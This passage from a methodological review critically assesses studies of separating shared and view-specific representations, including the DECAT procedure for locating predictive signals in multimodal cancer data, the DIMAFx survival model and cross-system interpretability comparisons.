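Ross and colleagues' study tests whether each coordinate corresponds to one factor, which separating the shared and view-specific blocks doesn't guarantee. All the models in the study had a single view, so it doesn't test the separation itself.

The slider task would detect some failures that leakage scores miss. If a model's view-specific code is the rotated displacement described earlier, the code contains no information about thickness, but a person who moved the thickness slider would see an off-centre digit swing around the middle of the image as it got thicker.

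One could test the split directly by giving people the same decoder with two different sets of sliders. One set would mix factors only within each block, and the other would mix them across blocks. Both sets could produce the same images, so neither would have easier targets. Participants could try to change one view without changing the other. If separation helps, this should be easier with the first set.

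*Latent Verse* (Alafrange, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) presents a practical tool that uses MultiLoReFT to divide embeddings into shared and modality-specific parts, then reports how well each part predicts chosen labels. In UK Biobank data, the shared part of heart recordings and heart scans separated men from women more clearly than either specific part did. We would expect this if sex affects both recordings and scans, so it is a reasonable check, but it doesn't show that the split corrected a mistake. A user study with biomedical researchers assessed the practical value of the whole tool, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the split. That would require a comparison with the same tool using unsplit embeddings.

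### False conclusions about where a signal comes from

*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?* (Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second outcome, but with fixed rules instead of human analysts. Its procedure, DECAT, takes a trained representation and a label to predict, such as whether a tumour has a certain mutation. It then classifies the predictive signal as shared between views, specific to one view, spurious or absent, or returns "indeterminate".

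The test used simulated tissue images and gene-activity measurements. Four groups of 50 independent factors generated the data: one for shared biology, one for the biology specific to each view, and one for batch effects, such as differences between hospitals. The researchers chose which factors determined each label, so they knew the correct verdict. They trained seven models on each of 365 simulated datasets, which gave 2,555 representations and 589,050 verdicts.

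Two of the models produce one embedding per view: CCA and a contrastive model like CLIP. The others produce separate shared and view-specific codes. They are a simplified version of JIVE, and DisentangledSSL with four different penalty weights. DECAT evaluates each view as follows:

1. Check whether the two views' embeddings agree more for the same patient than for different patients.
2. Check whether a linear classifier predicts the label better than it predicts shuffled labels.
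3. For separated models only, compare a classifier trained on the shared code with one trained on the view-specific code. Steiner and colleagues call this step *localisation*.
4. Train classifiers on two groups of patients and check that they rank a third group similarly. Also check that the classifier's scores stay stable when the mix of patients changes.

The models with one embedding per view never identified a view-specific signal. CCA's rate of wrongly labeling signals as shared rose from 1% for weak signals to 24% for the strongest, and from almost zero with 50 patients per group to 22% with 1,000. The separated models' rate stayed near zero at every signal strength and group size.

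These averages understate the problem for CCA, because many of the cases had no signal to mislabel. With 1,000 patients per group, CCA falsely called a signal shared in 22% of 1,400 cases. The 1,400 included 600 cases with no signal in the view being tested, 400 with a batch signal and 400 with a view-specific one. CCA called 25% of the batch signals shared, so it must have called about half of the view-specific signals shared too. By the same calculation, the contrastive model called at most 16% of the view-specific signals shared. It usually got these cases wrong in another way, probably by reporting no signal, since contrastive encoders tend to discard view-specific information.

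### How much the localisation step explains

Steiner and colleagues also ran the procedure without localisation. The table gives averages over all signal strengths:

| Models | Localisation | Shared signals identified | View-specific signals identified | False shared claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding per view | Unavailable | 96% | 0% | 16% |
| Separated | Used | 60% | 31% | 0% |
| Separated | Removed | 95% | 0% | 25% |

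Without localisation, the separated models led to more false claims that signals were shared than the models with one embedding did, so their advantage depends entirely on this step. The 31% score seems to count both views, though only one contains the signal, which would make 50% the highest possible score. For tissue images alone, the JIVE-style model identified 92% to 96% of view-specific signals, except when they were weak.

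The rules are partly responsible for the failure of the other models, which Steiner and colleagues attribute to the models' representations. Step 1 doesn't use the label, and an embedding trained to agree across views almost always passes it. Under the rules, any stable signal then counts as shared. A different rule could use the same embeddings to check whether both views predict the label. If a label depends only on the tissue image, the gene-activity embedding contains no information about it. DECAT already tests whether each view predicts the label, but it doesn't combine the results. The alternative rule would fail when each view contains independent evidence about the label, and separated codes could be more useful in that case.

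The separated models made few false claims, but they also missed 40% of the true shared signals, usually by returning "indeterminate". When Steiner and colleagues made the simulated measurements nonlinear, false shared claims stayed at or below 0.2%, but the JIVE-style model identified only 43% of shared signals and DisentangledSSL only 18%. A fairer comparison would adjust the rules so that both kinds of model identified the same proportion of true shared signals, then count the false claims.

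The batch effects are "false" only if a reader interprets them as biology. They influence both views, so they are shared factors by the definition used here, and a method that puts them in the shared code has separated the data correctly.

In the simulation, the separated models may have avoided this mistake only because their shared codes were too small. The two views shared 100 factors, 50 biological and 50 from batch effects, but the shared code had only 50 coordinates. Batch information that didn't fit could end up in the view-specific code, which would make localisation inconclusive. When the batch effects were twice as strong, they got into the shared code, and the separated models identified almost no shared biology. Separation can't distinguish biology from batch effects when the views share both, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as the stability check.

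The results for CCA may also depend on how Steiner and colleagues fitted it. They trained on 1,500 patients with 1,024 measurements in each view, so ordinary CCA would find at least 1,024 + 1,024 − 1,499 = 549 perfect correlations, whatever the data. Their appendix calls the first step of the JIVE-style model identical to CCA, but describes it as a decomposition of the covariance between the views and doesn't mention whitening. Without whitening, the step differs from CCA and is more likely to let strong view-specific variation into the embedding. A well-fitted CCA might therefore have a false-claim rate below 24%.

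### Results from 8,979 cancer patients

Steiner and colleagues then applied DECAT to tissue images and gene activity from 8,979 patients with 32 types of cancer. The models with one embedding per view had a false shared claim rate of 83% to 84%. The rate for DisentangledSSL was about 30% with weak penalties and 12% with strong ones, but 51% to 69% of its cases were "indeterminate".

These rates are less alarming than they look. Nobody knows the true source of the signals in real patients, so Steiner and colleagues made labels from the models' own outputs. They used CCA's canonical variates, the weighted sums it finds, as examples of shared signal, which made "shared" the correct verdict. But in the analysis of false claims, they treated canonical variates as spurious because the variates are correlated with cancer type, which made "shared" an error. They acknowledge that the stability check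 could hardly have detected the problem in this analysis because they had divided the patients at random, which made the groups too similar.

The view-specific labels give clearer evidence. They came from the gene-activity data that remained after the JIVE-style model removed the part it classified as shared. That model identified 96% of the signals for the strongest view-specific label, which is unsurprising because the label was derived from its output. But DisentangledSSL with strong penalties, which was not used to make the labels, identified 92% to 100%.

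The most useful result involves labels from outside the models. A classifier trained on the contrastive model's image embedding predicted whether a tumour had many mutations, but much of its success came from recognising the type of cancer. When Steiner and colleagues compared only patients with the same cancer type, the classifier's chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one fell by 0.24. The same measure fell by 0.08 for age and by 0.06 for mutations in the gene TP53. DECAT had flagged all three labels as spurious as the mix of patients became more extreme, without information about cancer type.

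This warning could help an analyst avoid a false conclusion, but it came from the stability check on an ordinary contrastive embedding, so it isn't evidence that separation helps. The same check worked for five models that used only tissue images. Across 16 genes, the frequency of warnings had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.94 with the drop in performance within cancer types. Some of this correlation may reflect how strong each classifier already was. In a separate analysis of breast cancer alone, Steiner and colleagues found that stronger classifiers produced more warnings.

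### Explaining predictions of cancer survival

In *Bridging the gap between Performance and Interpretability*, Eijpe, Lakbir and colleagues (2026) built DIMAFx, a separated model designed to explain its predictions. It predicts survival from tissue images and gene activity, using data on patients with breast (928), bladder (423), lung (463) and kidney (346) cancer. The model has one code specific to each view and two shared codes. One shared code describes image features in the context of gene activity, and the other describes gene activity in the context of image features.

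DIMAFx is trained with a penalty on the distance correlation between the two view-specific codes, and between the view-specific and shared ones. On average, it improved on the earlier model, DIMAF, by 10.1% on this measure. A version trained without the penalty had similar linear independence but did poorly on distance correlation, which is further evidence that an orthogonality score can miss nonlinear dependence. However, the test is not independent of the training, because both use the same measure.

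Low dependence also doesn't show that the codes labelled "shared" contain only shared information. The model computes them from both views, so they can include information found in only one view without raising the independence penalty, as long as the view-specific codes leave it out.

Separation didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Eijpe and colleagues measured how well the predicted risks ranked patients by survival. Overall, DIMAF and DIMAFx did at least as well as models without separation. DIMAF scored slightly higher on the standard measure, and DIMAFx scored higher on one that corrects for patients whose time of death is unknown.

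Breast cancer was an exception. On the corrected measure, the best breast cancer model used only tissue images, and the second best used only age and sex. Eijpe and colleagues nevertheless chose this cancer for their detailed study of explanations. An explanation can accurately describe a model that predicts poorly, but the patterns it reveals are then weaker evidence about the disease.

A pathologist reviewed the image features and gave them names such as "Tumor, solid pattern, abundant cytoplasm". The gene-activity features already had names because each represents a known biological pathway. Eijpe and colleagues then used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features that produced it, to find the most influential features. Most were in the shared codes. One combined solid tumour tissue with a late response to oestrogen, and the researchers judged it consistent with known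 breast cancer biology.

The pathologist's judgment doesn't test the separation, because the named features are inputs to it and a model without separation could use the same names. Agreement with known biology is also a weak test when the model's builders choose which features to discuss, since many combinations of tumour tissue and pathways would seem plausible. A stronger test would be to show pathologists explanations from the models with and without the penalty, without revealing which was which, and ask them to predict how the risk would change for new patients.

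### Whether shared features are more interpretable

The shared features in DIMAFx were the most influential, but that doesn't mean they were the most interpretable. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studied the related question of whether the most interpretable single units in one system are also the most likely to have a counterpart in another.

Their reasoning comes from identifiability theory. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the most economical solution for a network is to have each neuron represent one latent factor. These conditions include having exactly as many neurons as factors and no negative activations. If two networks recover the same factors in this way, each neuron in one should have a match in the other.

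For every unit, they computed an automated interpretability score, which doesn't involve human judges, and the unit's highest absolute correlation with any single unit in the other system. They then measured how strongly these two numbers were related:

- **Vision models.** The relationship was positive in all 12 comparisons among four networks.
- **Language models.** It was also positive among GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, but weaker.
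- **Macaque brains.** Recordings from two monkeys viewing 3,200 images gave a correlation of 0.158 when they matched the 110 neurons of one monkey to the 58 of the other, and 0.135 in the reverse direction. The p-values were 0.099 and 0.31.

Neither result from the monkeys is statistically significant. The correlations explain about 2% of the variance, and the uncertainty is large because there are so few neurons. The 95% interval for the weaker correlation runs from about −0.13 to 0.38, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one.

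The results for vision models are more consistent, but they don't establish that shared factors are easier to interpret, because matching single units can miss shared information. Suppose one network has separate units for two independent factors, a and b, of equal variance, while another has units for (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The networks contain the same information, but no unit in one has a correlation above 0.71 with a unit in the other. A low matching score can therefore mean that a unit mixes several shared factors, which would probably also make it hard to interpret.

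A third property, such as response reliability, could also raise both scores. A neuron with noisy responses will be hard to interpret and will correlate poorly with every other neuron. Comparing neurons with equally reliable responses would rule this out.

Crosscoders offer a closer comparison because they label features as shared or exclusive. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the training method itself makes exclusive features harder to interpret. Any comparison of the two kinds would need to correct for this bias, and should also match features by how often they are active.
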